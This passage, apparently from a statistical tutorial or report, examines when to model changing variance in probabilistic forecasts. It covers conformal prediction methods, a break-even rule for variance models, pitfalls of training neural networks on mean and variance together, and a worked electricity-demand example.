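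An effect of that size would be hard to exploit. If log κ changes by 0.16 for each standard deviation of the indicator, the variance of log κ is about 0.026, and ignoring this variation raises the pinball loss at the 5th percentile by roughly 3.5%. But if a direct quantile regression with an intercept and two predictors were fitted to 177 quarters, estimation error alone would raise the loss by nearly 4%, by the formula used earlier for the demand forecasts. This would roughly cancel the gain from using the indicator.

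Clark's much larger improvements are consistent with this because they came from a lasting change in variance. A stochastic volatility model uses recent errors to estimate whether the economy has become calmer or more turbulent, and the Great Moderation lasted long enough for those estimates to improve forecasts. In the model of Plagborg-Møller and colleagues, the scale depends on current indicators and not on its own past values, so it can track a lasting change only if the indicators do. A forecaster can therefore expect a variance model to correct the width of growth intervals after volatility has changed, but has much less reason to expect it to predict the change.

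## Can recalibrating the intervals afterwards replace a variance model?

Recalibration can make prediction intervals contain the right share of outcomes on average, even if the underlying model is poor. But it does not determine where the intervals should be wide or narrow. That requires a model of the spread or the quantiles, and if that model is wrong, conditional coverage will usually be wrong too.

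### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use a model's errors on data it was not fitted to. In the simplest version, split conformal prediction, the forecaster takes these steps:

1. Divide the past data at random into a training set and a calibration set of n cases.
2. Fit a forecast m(x) to the training set.
3. Calculate the absolute residual |y_i − m(x_i)| for every case in the calibration set.
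4. Find the k-th smallest of these residuals, Q, where k is p(n + 1) rounded up and p is the target coverage.
5. For a new case, report the interval from m(x) − Q to m(x) + Q.

The interval contains the new outcome with probability at least p, for any model, sample size and distribution of the data. This requires only that the data are exchangeable, meaning the calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to occur in any order. The new residual is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 residuals, so it is one of the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1). *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) shows that the coverage probability is also at most p + 1/(n + 1) when no residuals are tied.

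This guarantee is an average over all conditions and all calibration sets the forecaster might have drawn. With 100 calibration cases, the actual coverage of a 90% interval, averaged over conditions, typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. Forecasting data are also rarely exchangeable. If the calibration cases come from a calm year, the intervals will be too narrow in a crisis.

Suppose the electricity producer wants 80% intervals and has nine calibration hours. The absolute residuals are 10, 22, 34, 48 and 69 MW in five quiet hours, and 38, 79, 126 and 192 MW in four volatile ones. Since 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8, Q is the eighth smallest residual, 126 MW. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 50 MW in quiet hours and 150 MW in volatile ones, an interval of ±126 MW covers 99% of quiet hours and 60% of volatile ones. When quiet and volatile hours are equally common, average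 coverage is 79%, close to the intended 80%.

A larger calibration set would bring average coverage closer to 80% but would not remove the imbalance, because split conformal prediction with absolute residuals gives every interval the same width. The constant-spread forecast in the two-regime example has the same limitation.

### Dividing by the local spread

The first adaptive version divides each calibration residual by an estimate of the local standard deviation, κ̂(x), from the training set. Q is now the k-th smallest value of |y_i − m(x_i)|/κ̂(x_i), and the interval is

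m(x) ± Q κ̂(x).

When the residuals from the producer's nine hours are scaled by the correct standard deviations, the eighth smallest is 192/150 = 1.28. The intervals are then ±64 MW in quiet hours and ±192 MW in volatile ones, and both cover 80% of outcomes. Statnett's scaled intervals for the Skagerrak cables worked on the same principle.

Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2023), in *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression*, prove that this works whenever the location-scale model holds and m(x) and κ̂(x) are correct. The scaled residuals then have the same distribution at every x, so one value of Q works for all x. κ̂(x) only has to be correct up to a constant factor. If it is twice the true value everywhere, the scaled residuals and Q are half as large, and the interval does not change.

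They also ran a simulation in which the standard deviation was always 10% of the mean. Plain 90% intervals covered 95.1% of outcomes in the third of cases with the lowest variance, 90.4% in the middle third and 85.6% in the highest. Scaled intervals covered 90.5%, 90.2% and 89.8%. However, the scaled intervals used the true standard deviation, which a forecaster would have to estimate.

The error variance is hard to estimate from the training set. Romano and colleagues point out that a flexible model such as a neural network can fit its training data almost perfectly, so its training residuals show little about where its forecasts are unreliable. The correction Q adjusts the average size of the intervals but doesn't restore the lost information about which ones should be wider.

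Even a perfect estimate of spread may not be enough when the shape of the noise changes. *Regression Trees for Fast and Adaptive Prediction Intervals* (2024) gives an example in which the mean absolute residual is the same everywhere but the quantiles of the residuals are not. For instance, normal and Laplace noise can both have a mean absolute deviation of 1, so scaling by it would give both the same interval, but the correct 99% interval is ±3.2 for the normal and ±4.6 for the Laplace.

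### Recalibrating fitted quantiles

Conformalised quantile regression, which Romano and colleagues introduced, avoids estimating κ(x). The forecaster fits a lower and an upper quantile curve, q_lo(x) and q_hi(x), to the training set, and gives each calibration case the score

E_i = max{q_lo(x_i) − y_i, y_i − q_hi(x_i)}.

The score is positive if the outcome lies outside the fitted interval and negative if it lies inside. With a fitted interval from 900 to 1,080 MW, an outcome of 1,100 MW scores 20 and one of 1,050 MW scores −30. Q is again the k-th smallest score, and the recalibrated interval is

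q_lo(x) − Q to q_hi(x) + Q.

If the original intervals were too wide on average, Q is negative and the method narrows them. A forecaster who needs only one quantile can recalibrate that quantile's curve alone, using the scores y_i − q(x_i).

Recalibration can correct some of the smoothing bias in a location-only fit. In the earlier example with h = 0.2, the smoothed 0.9-quantile covered 98.6% of outcomes where κ was 0.25 and 90.4% where it was 2. If the two conditions are equally common, recalibration lowers the curve by about 0.21 in both, and coverage becomes 91.5% and 88.5%. A single constant happens to remove most of the error here because the shift is large relative to the spread in the quiet condition, where coverage was furthest off, and small relative to the spread in the noisy one.

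It works less well when the fitted quantiles overestimate or underestimate how much the spread changes. Suppose the producer's model estimates the standard deviation correctly in quiet hours, but estimates 100 MW in volatile hours when the true value is 150 MW. The table shows the resulting 90% intervals, assuming normal errors, equal numbers of quiet and volatile hours, and a very large calibration set.

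| Method | Half-width in MW, quiet / volatile | Coverage, quiet / volatile | Average coverage | Average half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted quantiles, not recalibrated | 82 / 164 | 90% / 73% | 81% | 123 |
| Split conformal, constant width | 192 / 192 | 99.99% / 80% | 90% | 192 |
| Scaled residuals | 105 / 209 | 96% / 84% | 90% | 157 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 118 / 200 | 98% / 82% | 90% | 159 |
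| Correct quantiles | 82 / 247 | 90% / 90% | 90% | 164 |

Recalibration widened the quiet intervals, which were already correct, along with the volatile ones that needed it, because it can only multiply all widths by the same factor or add the same amount to each. Both adaptive methods still did better than a constant width because their model of the spread was partly right.

### Why shorter intervals are not always better

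Romano and colleagues compared the methods on 11 data sets, using 20 random splits of each. They scaled the outcomes by their average absolute value and targeted 90% coverage.

| Method | Average width, random forests | Average width, neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, constant width | 2.24 | 2.16 |
| Scaled residuals | 1.82 | 1.81 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 1.41 | 1.40 |
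| Quantile regression, not recalibrated | 2.23 | 1.49 |

All the conformal methods covered about 90% of outcomes on average. Without recalibration, the random forests covered 92.6% and the neural networks 88.5%. Quantile regression alone accounts for most of the reduction in width with neural networks, but with random forests its intervals were hardly narrower than the constant-width ones until Romano and colleagues recalibrated them. They suggest this may be because recalibration can shrink intervals that cover too much, and because it let them tune the levels of the fitted quantiles by cross-validation. Sesia and Candès (2019) prove in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* that, under additional assumptions, conformalised quantile regression is efficient in large samples.

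But average width is an imperfect measure of whether intervals adapt correctly. In the producer's example, both adaptive methods gave shorter intervals on average than the correct quantiles, with the same average coverage. Their intervals were narrower in volatile hours, where each extra percentage point of coverage requires the most additional megawatts of width. A forecaster who chose the shortest intervals would have picked the scaled residuals and missed 16% of outcomes in volatile hours. The interval score avoids this problem because its expected value is best for the correct quantiles.

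Simm, Hoose and Beucler (2026) give a more extreme case in *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates*. They forecast six cloud processes whose rates vary by several orders of magnitude. Constant-width intervals and conformalised quantile regression both covered roughly 90% of outcomes overall, and the constant-width intervals were the narrowest on average for every process. But for the rate at which cloud droplets merge into raindrops, the constant-width intervals covered nearly all the small values and far fewer than 90% of the large ones, while conformalised quantile regression covered about 90% throughout the range.

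These groups were based on the true outcome, which is unknown when the forecast is made. Even a perfect interval would miss more often among unusually large outcomes, so the comparison does not directly test conditional coverage. It does show that average coverage can hide poor coverage of the values that matter most for heavy rain.

### When the scale is wrong in one place

Scaling can make intervals worse where the estimated spread is badly wrong. Suppose the producer has three equally common kinds of hour, with standard deviations of 50, 50 and 150 MW, but the model estimates 50, 150 and 150 MW. The correct 90% intervals are ±82, ±82 and ±247 MW. Plain split conformal prediction gives ±157 MW everywhere, while scaled residuals give ±72, ±216 and ±216 MW. Scaling brings the intervals closer to the correct ones in the first and third kinds of hour but moves them further away in the second,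 where the model's estimate is three times the true value.

Neither score is best everywhere, so a forecaster may want to use both. *COINS* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to combine scores with complementary strengths. For a 90% interval with 999 calibration cases, the method has 100 exclusions to divide between the scores. It first excludes the most extreme cases on one score, then the most extreme remaining cases on the next. The final interval contains the candidate outcomes that are not excluded in any round. It is never wider than the overlap of separate intervals, one for each score, that divide the permitted 10% of misses in the same way. At least one score still needs to reflect the true spread in each condition.

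Errors like these may be common. In simulations by Dewolf and colleagues, most methods estimated the variance about right in noisy regions but far too high in quiet ones, often as high as in the noisy regions. The researchers imitated this error by giving the scaled method a deliberately wrong variance estimate, then divided the test cases into three groups by that estimate. The scaled intervals covered 88.6%, 89.7% and 93.1% of the cases in the three groups, while the plain intervals covered 90.5% in each.

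The plain intervals appear perfect in this check, but the same kind of interval covered 95.1% and 85.6% when the groups reflected the true variance. The wrong variance estimate put low-variance and high-variance cases in the same groups, which hid the errors, as in the simulation by Braun and colleagues. Someone who uses the same variance model to build the intervals and form the groups may therefore not notice that the model is wrong.

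### What no method can guarantee

Ideally, an interval would have at least 90% coverage at every x, whatever the distribution of the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that such an exact guarantee is impossible without assumptions about the distribution. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes that any method offering this guarantee with continuous covariates must produce trivial prediction sets.

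Guaranteeing 90% coverage at every x is difficult because the data may contain no other case with exactly the same x as the one being forecast. The outcome could behave completely differently in a tiny region around that point, and no finite sample could rule this out. One way to meet the guarantee is to report the whole number line 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise, but this is useless as a forecast.

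Mondrian conformal prediction can guarantee coverage for a limited number of groups, such as winter evenings or summer afternoons, by calculating a separate Q for each group. Dewolf and colleagues tested this on six real data sets with between 372 and 9,568 cases, using three groups based on estimated variance. Separate calibration kept coverage close to 90% in each group. With one calibration for all groups, coverage was often far above or below 90%, even for scaled residuals.

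Each group needs its own calibration data. A 90% interval needs at least nine cases per group, and a 99% interval needs at least 99, because otherwise k exceeds n and the interval is infinitely wide. The guarantee applies to each group as a whole, so coverage can still vary within a group.

### When modelling the variance widens the intervals

A variance model also adds estimation error, and recalibration widens the intervals to compensate. Wu, Leisen and Rubio (2026), in *Conformalized Regression for Continuous Bounded Outcomes*, measured this for outcomes between 0 and 1, such as proportions. They simulated outcomes with normal noise on the logit scale, log{y/(1 − y)}, where the variance was either constant or changing. They fitted constant-variance and changing-variance models to each type of data, with three covariates, and recalibrated the intervals with split conformal prediction. The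 table gives the average width of the 90% intervals.

| Observations | True variance constant: constant / varying model | True variance changing: constant / varying model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.511 / 0.638 | 0.649 / 0.737 |
| 100 | 0.460 / 0.494 | 0.597 / 0.620 |
| 500 | 0.440 / 0.441 | 0.576 / 0.570 |
| 1,000 | 0.439 / 0.440 | 0.574 / 0.569 |

With 50 observations, an unnecessary variance model made the intervals 25% wider. Even when the variance did change, modelling it made them 13% wider. The model with changing variance has eight parameters instead of five, and split conformal prediction leaves only part of the data for fitting them. With 1,000 observations, the unnecessary model barely widened the intervals, and the necessary one made them about 1% narrower.

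Much of the penalty in small samples comes from splitting the data. Full conformal prediction uses every observation for both fitting and calibration, but has to refit the model for each candidate value of the new outcome. With 50 observations and constant variance, full conformal prediction reduced the penalty for the unnecessary variance model from 25% to 6%.

The spread varied little in these simulations. The variance of log κ on the logit scale was about 0.02, which by the earlier approximation raises the pinball loss of a constant-spread forecast by only about 3% at the 0.95-quantile. The study also measured only average coverage, so any improvement in conditional coverage would not show up in its results. It is good evidence that a variance model can do harm in small samples, but weak evidence about how much one helps when the spread changes a lot.

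Wu and colleagues also show how to keep the intervals between 0 and 1. Scaled residuals give symmetric intervals, which can extend past those limits and don't reflect the skewness near them. Their preferred method fits a whole distribution F(y | x) and scores each outcome by |Φ⁻¹{F(y | x)}|. The interval then runs from the Φ(−Q)-quantile to the Φ(Q)-quantile of the fitted distribution. This is the same as scaling the residuals when the fitted distribution is normal, but it allows asymmetric intervals for outcomes such as wind power. The method depends even more on the model than scaling does, because it uses the shape of the fitted distribution as well as its spread.

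### Correcting the scores with a second quantile regression

Plassier, Fishkov and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Conformity Scores for Better Conditional Coverage*, aim to improve conditional coverage without modelling the whole distribution. Their method divides the calibration set in two. For a 90% interval, it uses the first part to estimate the 0.9-quantile of the absolute residual at each x, τ̂(x), by quantile regression. It then divides the residuals in the second part by τ̂(x) and finds Q as before. The interval is

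m(x) ± Q τ̂(x).

This method resembles the scaled method, but τ̂(x) estimates the quantile that determines the interval's width, not the standard deviation or the mean absolute residual. It can therefore adapt when the tails of the noise change but the standard deviation does not. It also uses residuals from data not used to fit the forecast, so overfitting does not make them too small. The forecaster can apply the same correction to other scores, or subtract the estimated quantile instead of dividing by it.

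How well it works depends on how accurate the estimate of that quantile is. In a simulation with normal noise whose standard deviation was x², Plassier and colleagues mixed the true quantile with increasing amounts of random error. As the error grew, coverage in the worst tenth of conditions fell from 90% with the true quantile to 84%, 75% and then 59%. The guarantee of 90% average coverage held throughout.

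They also tested the method on real data sets with several outcomes to predict at once. Their main measure was the lowest coverage in any slice of the covariate space containing at least a fifth of the data. Three standard conformal methods fell short of the target on most data sets, and the correction improved all three on every data set. The prediction sets' median size fell but their average size rose, probably because the method made some sets much larger in difficult conditions. Conformalised quantile regression already had competitive conditional coverage, so the gain over an existing quantile model may be modest.

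### Why this does not repair credible intervals

All these methods produce prediction intervals, not credible intervals. Recalibration can move a fitted 0.9-quantile curve up or down, but a credible interval around that curve still needs an appropriate learning rate or a sandwich correction.

A conformal interval can bound a conditional median, but the result is very wide. An interval that misses the median lies entirely on one side of it, so it misses the outcome at least half the time. A 95% prediction interval misses 5% of outcomes, so it can miss the median in at most 10% of cases, which makes it a valid 90% interval for the median.

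*Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) proves that, without assumptions about the distribution, inference about the conditional median is as difficult as prediction. For the producer with a standard deviation of 50 MW, a 95% prediction interval extends about 98 MW either side of the centre, however many hours are available. With 1,000 hours under identical conditions, the usual large-sample formula gives a 90% interval for the median of about ±3 MW. The narrower interval relies on assuming that the hours share the same distribution or, when conditions vary, that the quantile changes smoothly with them.

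## What does a variance model cost, and when does it pay?

A variance model uses a limited number of past errors to estimate how the spread changes, so its estimates contain some error. The gain from replacing a constant-spread forecast outweighs this error roughly when the variance of log κ(x) exceeds p/(2n), where n is the number of past observations and p is the number of extra parameters. A few hundred observations are often enough for a simple model. The larger risks are assuming the wrong shape for the noise and, with neural networks, training that treats errors from a poor fit as noise.

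### The break-even rule

Take a constant-spread forecast with the correct centre and normal noise. Ignoring the changes in spread raises its pinball loss by a share of about (ξ²/2) × Var{log κ(x)}. A variance model can remove this excess, but it estimates log κ(x) with an error ε, which puts its quantile off by about κ(x)ξε. Since an error δ adds about ½fδ² to the expected loss, the model has a relative excess loss of its own:

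(ξ²/2) × E(ε²).

The factor ξ²/2 appears in both expressions, so it cancels. The variance model is worth using when Var{log κ(x)} is larger than E(ε²), whichever tail quantile the forecaster needs.

To find E(ε²), suppose that log κ(x) is a constant plus a linear function of p covariates, each measured from its average. Kolar and Sharpnack (2012), in *Variance function estimation in high-dimensions*, call this a common choice, because it keeps the variance positive and lets it range over several orders of magnitude. An observation with error e contributes −log κ − e²/(2κ²) to the normal log-likelihood. The derivative of this with respect to log κ is z² − 1, where z = e/κ, and the variance of that derivative is 2. With n observations at a single κ, the estimate of log κ would therefore have a variance of 1/(2n). With covariate vectors w_i, the covariance matrix of the p coefficients is ½(Σ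 w_j w_j′)⁻¹, and the average variance of the fitted log κ(x) over the data is

(1/n) Σ w_i′ {½(Σ w_j w_j′)⁻¹} w_i = p/(2n).

The constant does not count towards p, because a constant-spread forecast has to estimate it too. The rule is therefore

**Var{log κ(x)} > p/(2n), or n > p / [2 Var{log κ(x)}].**

The table applies it to two equally common regimes.

| Ratio of standard deviations | Variance of log κ | Observations to break even, p = 1 | Observations to break even, p = 10 |
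|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.0023 | 220 | 2,200 |
| 1.2 | 0.0083 | 60 | 600 |
| 1.5 | 0.041 | 12 | 120 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 4 | 42 |

A variance model yields no gain at the break-even number of observations, half of the possible gain at twice that number, and 90% at ten times that number.

The rule assumes small errors, which is questionable for the bottom row. With 42 observations and ten parameters, the typical error in log κ is 0.35, so the estimated standard deviation is often wrong by a third or more. The rule also assumes independent observations, a known mean, and a correct variance model with no wiggliness penalty. If the model captures only part of the variation in log κ(x), only that part counts on the left-hand side. With a penalty, the effective degrees of freedom are a rough substitute for p.

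The simulation by Wu and colleagues, in which variance models widened the intervals in small samples, is a rough check on the rule. The variance of log κ was about 0.02 and the variance model had three extra parameters, so the rule gives 75 observations for fitting, or 150 in total if half go to calibration. In the simulation, the variance model started to give narrower intervals somewhere between 100 and 500 observations.

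The rule does not apply to a location-only quantile fit. The fitted curves already follow the spread, so the fit does not have the excess loss that the rule compares with p/(2n).

### Heavy tails raise the requirement

A Gaussian variance model is fitted to squared errors, which a few extreme outcomes can dominate. If the noise has kurtosis K = E(z⁴), the variance of the estimated log κ(x) is (K − 1)/2 times as large as with normal noise, for which K is 3. The factor is 2.5 for Laplace noise and 4 for Student's t noise with five degrees of freedom. With four degrees of freedom or fewer, the kurtosis is infinite, so the rule gives no finite sample size.

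*Variance Function Estimation* (Davidian and Carroll, 1986) shows that most methods amount to a regression whose response is some transformation of the absolute residuals, such as their square. The choice matters a lot when the tails are heavy. The table gives the break-even sample size for standard deviations in the ratio 1 to 1.2 and ten extra parameters, assuming the forecaster uses the correct ξ for each kind of noise.

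| Response in the variance regression | Normal noise | Laplace noise | t noise, 5 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared residuals (Gaussian likelihood) | 600 | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| Absolute residuals | 690 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Logarithm of squared residuals | 1,500 | 2,000 | 1,600 |

Estimating the variance from absolute residuals takes 14% more data than from squared ones when the noise is normal, but less than half as much when it follows the t distribution. Taking logarithms of the residuals is inefficient for normal noise because residuals close to zero become large negative numbers. The logarithms also need a correction for bias. *Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets* (2026) describes the log-squared residual as a noisy, biased observation of the log variance. For normal noise the bias is −1.27, and ignoring it makes the estimated standard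 deviation 47% too low.

Standard software can fit variance models. Stata's *hetregress* command, for example, models the variance as an exponential function of chosen covariates. It uses maximum likelihood by default but can also use Harvey's two-step method, which works with the logs of the squared residuals.

### A normal model or a direct quantile estimate?

A forecaster with a variance model can take every quantile from a normal distribution, or can estimate each quantile directly. With n independent observations under identical conditions, the normal model's estimate is the sample mean plus ξ times the sample standard deviation. For normal outcomes the variances of these two are κ²/n and about κ²/(2n), and they are independent, so the estimated quantile has variance

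(κ²/n)(1 + ξ²/2).

The direct estimate has variance τ(1 − τ)/(nf²), with f = φ(ξ)/κ. The table compares them in units of κ²/n.

| Quantile | Normal model | Direct estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.57 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 2.92 | 1.6 |
| 0.95 | 2.35 | 4.47 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 3.71 | 13.9 | 3.8 |

For the producer with 1,000 past hours and a standard deviation of 50 MW, the standard error of the 0.99-quantile is 3.0 MW with the normal model and 5.9 MW with the direct estimate. The direct estimate depends on about ten observations in the tail, while the normal model uses all 1,000.

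That advantage depends on the noise being normal. If the noise instead follows the right-skewed gamma distribution used earlier, with shape 4, the true 0.95-quantile is 1.88 standard deviations above the mean, but the normal model puts it at 1.64 however much data there is. In units of κ², the normal model's mean squared error is about 5.0/n + 0.054, against 10.7/n for the direct estimate. The normal model is more accurate up to about 105 observations. With 1,000 observations, its mean squared error is 5.5 times that of the direct estimate.

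The normal model never has an advantage at the 0.05-quantile of the same distribution. Its variance is 1.72/n, against 1.01/n for the direct estimate, which is precise there because gamma outcomes are concentrated near their lower limit. The normal model is also biased by a third of a standard deviation.

When conditions vary, a useful compromise is to model the mean and the spread but take ξ from the standardised residuals instead of the normal distribution, as filtered historical simulation does for share returns. This limits the inefficient step, estimating a tail quantile from few observations, to one estimate for the whole data set instead of one for every coefficient of the curve.

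In the earlier example, with 1,800 observations and a curve with 30 coefficients, direct estimation of the 0.95-quantile added 3.7% to the pinball loss. A normal model with 30 coefficients for the mean and ten more for the spread would add about 1.2%, and the compromise about 1.3%. These figures assume normal noise, a correct location-scale model and a spread that varies little. If the skewness changes with the conditions, the compromise is biased too, and direct estimation is safer once there is enough data.

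### When a neural network learns the mean and variance together

Many neural-network forecasters have two outputs, the mean μ(x) and the variance κ²(x), and train both on the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, ½ log κ² + (y − μ)²/(2κ²). Training moves each output against its gradient. For the mean, the gradient is

(μ − y)/κ²,

and for the variance it is {κ² − (y − μ)²}/(2κ⁴). Suppose the network has not yet learned some part of the pattern and makes errors of about 3 there, while its errors elsewhere are about 0.1. The variance output adapts to both, so κ becomes 3 in the poorly fitted region and 0.1 in the other. The pull on the mean is then 3/9 = 0.33 in the first region and 0.1/0.01 = 10 in the second. The network spends its effort on observations it already fits well and treats the others as noise.

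A network trained to predict both mean and variance can still fit the mean poorly after very long training. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained such a network on a sine wave with very little noise. After 10 million updates it still missed part of the wave, although a network trained on squared error found a near-perfect fit within 100,000. They attribute the failure to the gradients of the likelihood loss, which depend so strongly on the predicted variance that the network did not reach the true mean, even though the true mean minimises the expected loss.

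Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each observation's loss by κ^(2β) and treats that factor as fixed when computing gradients. The pull on the mean becomes (μ − y)/κ^(2−2β). Setting β = 0 gives the original likelihood, and setting β = 1 trains the mean as if on squared error. At β = 0.5, which Seitzer and colleagues found was generally the best compromise, the two regions in the example pull equally hard on the mean.

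Evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how often this happens is mixed. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) derives the same gradient for data in which some outcomes are rare, and also concludes that a large predicted variance suppresses learning of the mean. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, found related instability on real data. They trained small networks 50 times at each of several sample sizes and recorded how much the CRPS differed between runs. With 100 training observations of bicycle rentals in Seoul, only 5.9% of runs scored within 10% of the average. For power use in Tetouan, Morocco, the worst case was at 20 observations, where practically no runs scored within that range.

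On both data sets, β-NLL made the differences between runs shrink much more steadily as the training data grew. On a third data set, from a simulated robot arm, training for longer or restarting from several random points helped only partly. This supports the idea that the loss function is to blame, but Zhan and colleagues do not claim to have found the complete mechanism. They also saw no such peaks on artificial data with unequal variance, where the pattern was easier to learn.

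Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, found that networks that learned the mean and variance jointly predicted the mean about as accurately as networks with a constant variance on molecular, image and tabular data. They suspect that some earlier studies reported less accurate mean predictions because they stopped training when the likelihood was best on held-out data, before the mean had finished improving.

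The predicted variance can collapse when a network has enough parameters to pass through every training observation, including its noise. The residuals go to zero, and the loss then keeps falling as the predicted variance shrinks. *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2023) examined such failures in overparameterised networks. For one molecular energy, the average negative log-likelihood on new data was 281, against −1.69 for a constant variance set on held-out data. Multiplying all the predicted variances by a single factor, also estimated on held-out data, reduced it to −1.94. The original variances distinguished more certain predictions from less certain ones, but their overall scale was wrong. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026), the collapse pushed the same measure above a million at every training size unless the researchers set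 a minimum for the predicted standard deviation.

Training the mean and variance together can also help. *Heteroscedastic Neural Networks for Path Loss Prediction with Link-Specific Uncertainty* (2025) compared three designs for predicting how much a radio signal weakens. The design in which the mean and variance shared all their parameters had the best validation likelihood, 3.37 against 3.46 for separate networks (lower is better), and varied far less between runs. In *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2025) predicted quantities from particle physics and got a more accurate mean by training on the Gaussian likelihood than on squared error. One proposed remedy, which has the network output μ/κ² and −1/(2κ²) instead of the mean and variance, gave the least accurate mean when the data had no noise, so a remedy is worth testing before adopting it by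 default.

Jordahn and colleagues recommend training the network to predict only the mean, then fitting a linear variance model to held-out data with the network's internal features as covariates. With only 200 held-out observations, an ensemble of such models beat jointly trained networks on one molecular target. A more flexible variance model did worse on another target, even after tuning, and failed badly with a weak penalty.

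One version of the linear model gave 90% intervals with the same average width as constant-width conformal intervals and almost the same coverage, 89.4% against 89.9%. Its interval scores were much better, with an average rank of 1.7 among nine methods against 5.1 for the conformal intervals, so it distributed the width better across forecasts. But its 99% intervals covered only 96.9% of outcomes, as expected if the errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution.

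Bias in the fitted mean still distorts the variance estimate when the variance is fitted second, because, as *Variance Estimation* points out, smoothing the squared residuals cannot remove that bias. If the mean is off by half a standard deviation in some region, the estimated standard deviation there is about 12% too high, however many observations there are. The same can happen in qgam's Gaussian model if its curve for the mean is too stiff. Variance collapse is much less likely in that model, because a spline with 10 or 20 coefficients cannot pass through thousands of observations.

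### A procedure for deciding

These results favour starting with a simple forecast and adding to it only when held-out data justify the addition:

1. Fit a forecast without a variance model, and check its coverage on held-out data within bins of each covariate and of the forecast itself.
2. If coverage differs between bins, add a scale model with one or two coefficients.
3. Compare the pinball loss of the two forecasts on held-out data, and test whether the difference could be chance.
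4. Keep the scale model only if coverage or loss improves, then consider the next covariate in the same way.

The qgam package has functions for the first step. According to Fasiolo and Griffiths, `cqcheck` divides the data into bins along one or two covariates and compares the share of outcomes below the curve in each bin with binomial limits. `check` does the same along the fitted quantile, with ten bins by default. Both use the data the model was fitted to, but `cqcheck` also accepts new data. Pairs of covariates are worth checking too. In the manual's simulated example, the check along one covariate no longer shows a problem, but a grid of two covariates reveals an interaction that the model lacks.

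A single bin outside its limits is weak evidence, because with ten bins and 95% limits, a correct forecast has up to a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. A steady trend across neighbouring bins is more convincing. Real errors can also go undetected in small bins. In a bin of 100 cases, a 0.95-quantile forecast can have one to ten misses and stay within the limits.

The third step is to subtract one forecast's pinball loss from the other's on each occasion and divide the average difference by its standard error. Economists call this the Diebold–Mariano test. Errors in neighbouring hours are correlated, so the standard error has to allow for this, for instance by averaging the differences over whole weeks first. Researchers often publish comparisons without this test. In the qgam paper, Fasiolo and colleagues compare two models of Sydney electricity demand by their pinball loss over three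 months. They report no test of the difference, though they warn that the test period is short, especially for judging extreme quantiles.

The scale model in that example is a good starting point for others. The quantile depends on the day of the week, the time of day, the temperature, the time of year and the previous day's demand, but the variance depends only on the time of year. In the fitted curves, the effect of the previous day's demand grows with the quantile level, so demand is probably more variable after a day of high demand. The previous day's demand could therefore be added to the scale model next.

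Trying many covariates adds error that p does not reflect. If a forecaster tests 43 unrelated, useless indicators and keeps the one that seems to predict the spread best, it adds about as much error as six coefficients chosen in advance. Kolar and Sharpnack penalise the coefficients to handle long lists of candidates, as does *Mean and variance estimation in high-dimensional heteroscedastic models with non-convex penalties* (2014). A forecaster with a few hundred observations may do better to pick one or two covariates, such as temperature for electricity demand, for practical reasons.

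### The procedure applied to one forecast

Suppose the producer forecasts the 0.95-quantile of evening demand by adding a fixed margin to expected demand. Mild and hot evenings are equally common, and errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50 MW on mild evenings and 100 MW on hot ones. The producer does not know this, but has 500 past evenings for fitting and another 500 for testing. The figures below are averages over many such data sets.

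With the best fixed margin, 131 MW, demand exceeds the forecast on about 25 of the 500 test evenings, as intended. About one of these misses falls on the 250 mild evenings and 24 fall on the 250 hot ones. The binomial check allows between 6 and 20 misses in each group, so both groups fail.

The producer then adds one coefficient that lets the standard deviation differ between mild and hot evenings. With 500 observations, estimating this coefficient adds only about 0.14% to the pinball loss. The margins become about 82 and 164 MW, and each group now has about 12.5 misses.

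The average pinball loss falls from 8.8 to 7.7 MW, or 12%. If each megawatt-hour of shortfall costs €95 and each megawatt-hour of surplus costs €5, the producer saves about €110 for each hour forecast. The difference in loss has a standard deviation of 6.9 MW across evenings, so the standard error of the average over 500 evenings is 0.31 MW. The average improvement of 1.1 MW is about 3.5 standard errors, so the producer keeps the scale model.

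Next, the producer considers a flexible curve for the spread, which would add nine coefficients. By the break-even rule, it has to explain at least 9/1,000 = 0.009 more of the variance of log κ. A further 20% difference in κ between two equally common kinds of evening would contribute only 0.0083. That is too little to justify the curve, but enough to justify a single coefficient for the same difference, which has to explain only 0.001.

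The producer would struggle to confirm such a small gain, though. If the standard deviations differed only by a factor of 1.2, modelling the difference would lower the loss by about 1%, and the producer would need roughly 3,000 test evenings for the average improvement to reach two standard errors. A scale model can therefore improve the forecasts long before a test can confirm the improvement, but leaving it out in such a case would raise the loss only slightly.

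The procedure gives a different answer if the producer starts from a location-only quantile fit with temperature among its covariates. Coverage would already be close to 95% on both mild and hot evenings, and letting the scale vary would hardly change the loss. But the location-only fit's credible intervals would still be too wide on mild evenings and too narrow on hot ones, and the producer cannot detect this from held-out data. A producer who needs those intervals has to use the estimated κ(x) to decide whether to model the scale, and a twofold difference in κ(x) is enough to justify the second formula in qgam.
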